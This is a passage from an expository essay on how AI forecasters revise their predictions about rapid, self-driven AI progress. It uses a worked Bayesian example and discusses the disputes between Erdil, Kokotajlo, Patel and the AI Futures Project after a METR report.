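Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts a more specific step, that AI could keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of such a runaway improvement over the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agree that this is not a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55%, his odds are 5 to 11 times Erdil's,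 about as much as one or two missed payments changed the loan officer's odds of a break.

Nobody has seen a feedback loop of this kind from start to finish, so neither forecaster has relevant experience. Their disagreement is therefore a poor example of old intuitions against new ones. Erdil's estimate, though the later of the two, is much earlier than the one he gave in 2025.

### Adaptive revision or overreaction

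A large change of mind can reflect either good judgement or too much attention to the latest news. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters who made major updates after METR's report were probably wise to do so, but that needing to change their views so much shows they had been wrong before. AI companies had already said publicly that their research was speeding up. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a company's statement about itself is weaker evidence than an outside investigation, so forecasters could reasonably update less on the companies' claims than on METR's report.

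How much a forecaster should revise a belief depends on how reliable the new evidence is. In an invented example, a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival model that gave it a 40% chance. If the speed-up were certain, confidence in the favoured model should fall to 47%, because 0.9 × 0.04 is slightly less than 0.1 × 0.4. But the forecaster has only METR's estimate. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. Confidence should then fall only to 75%. Treating an uncertain estimate as a fact is the kind of mistake Massey and Wu found when students paid too little attention to how informative each ball was.

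Revisions can also be too small. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to give it 50% next month should already say 50%. The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should therefore be hard to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, though individual forecasters sometimes move the other way. A run of surprising news could explain this, but it seems more likely that forecasters have repeatedly revised too little. Moving every forecast earlier out of habit would still be a mistake, because that intuition would come entirely from the past few years.

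Both November revisions were probably in the right direction. Patel's looks more like adaptive expertise, because Patel explained which relation had changed and which had not. Patel now expects rapid progress in AI research but still thinks missing learning abilities hold models back in other work. The AI Futures Project changed its dates before it knew what was wrong with its model, so it is harder to tell whether it changed them by the right amount.

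One way to guard against both mistakes is to decide beforehand what would justify a change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends such triggers to governments. Its examples include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it published its probabilities in August, so anyone could see in November how improbable METR's estimate was under its model.
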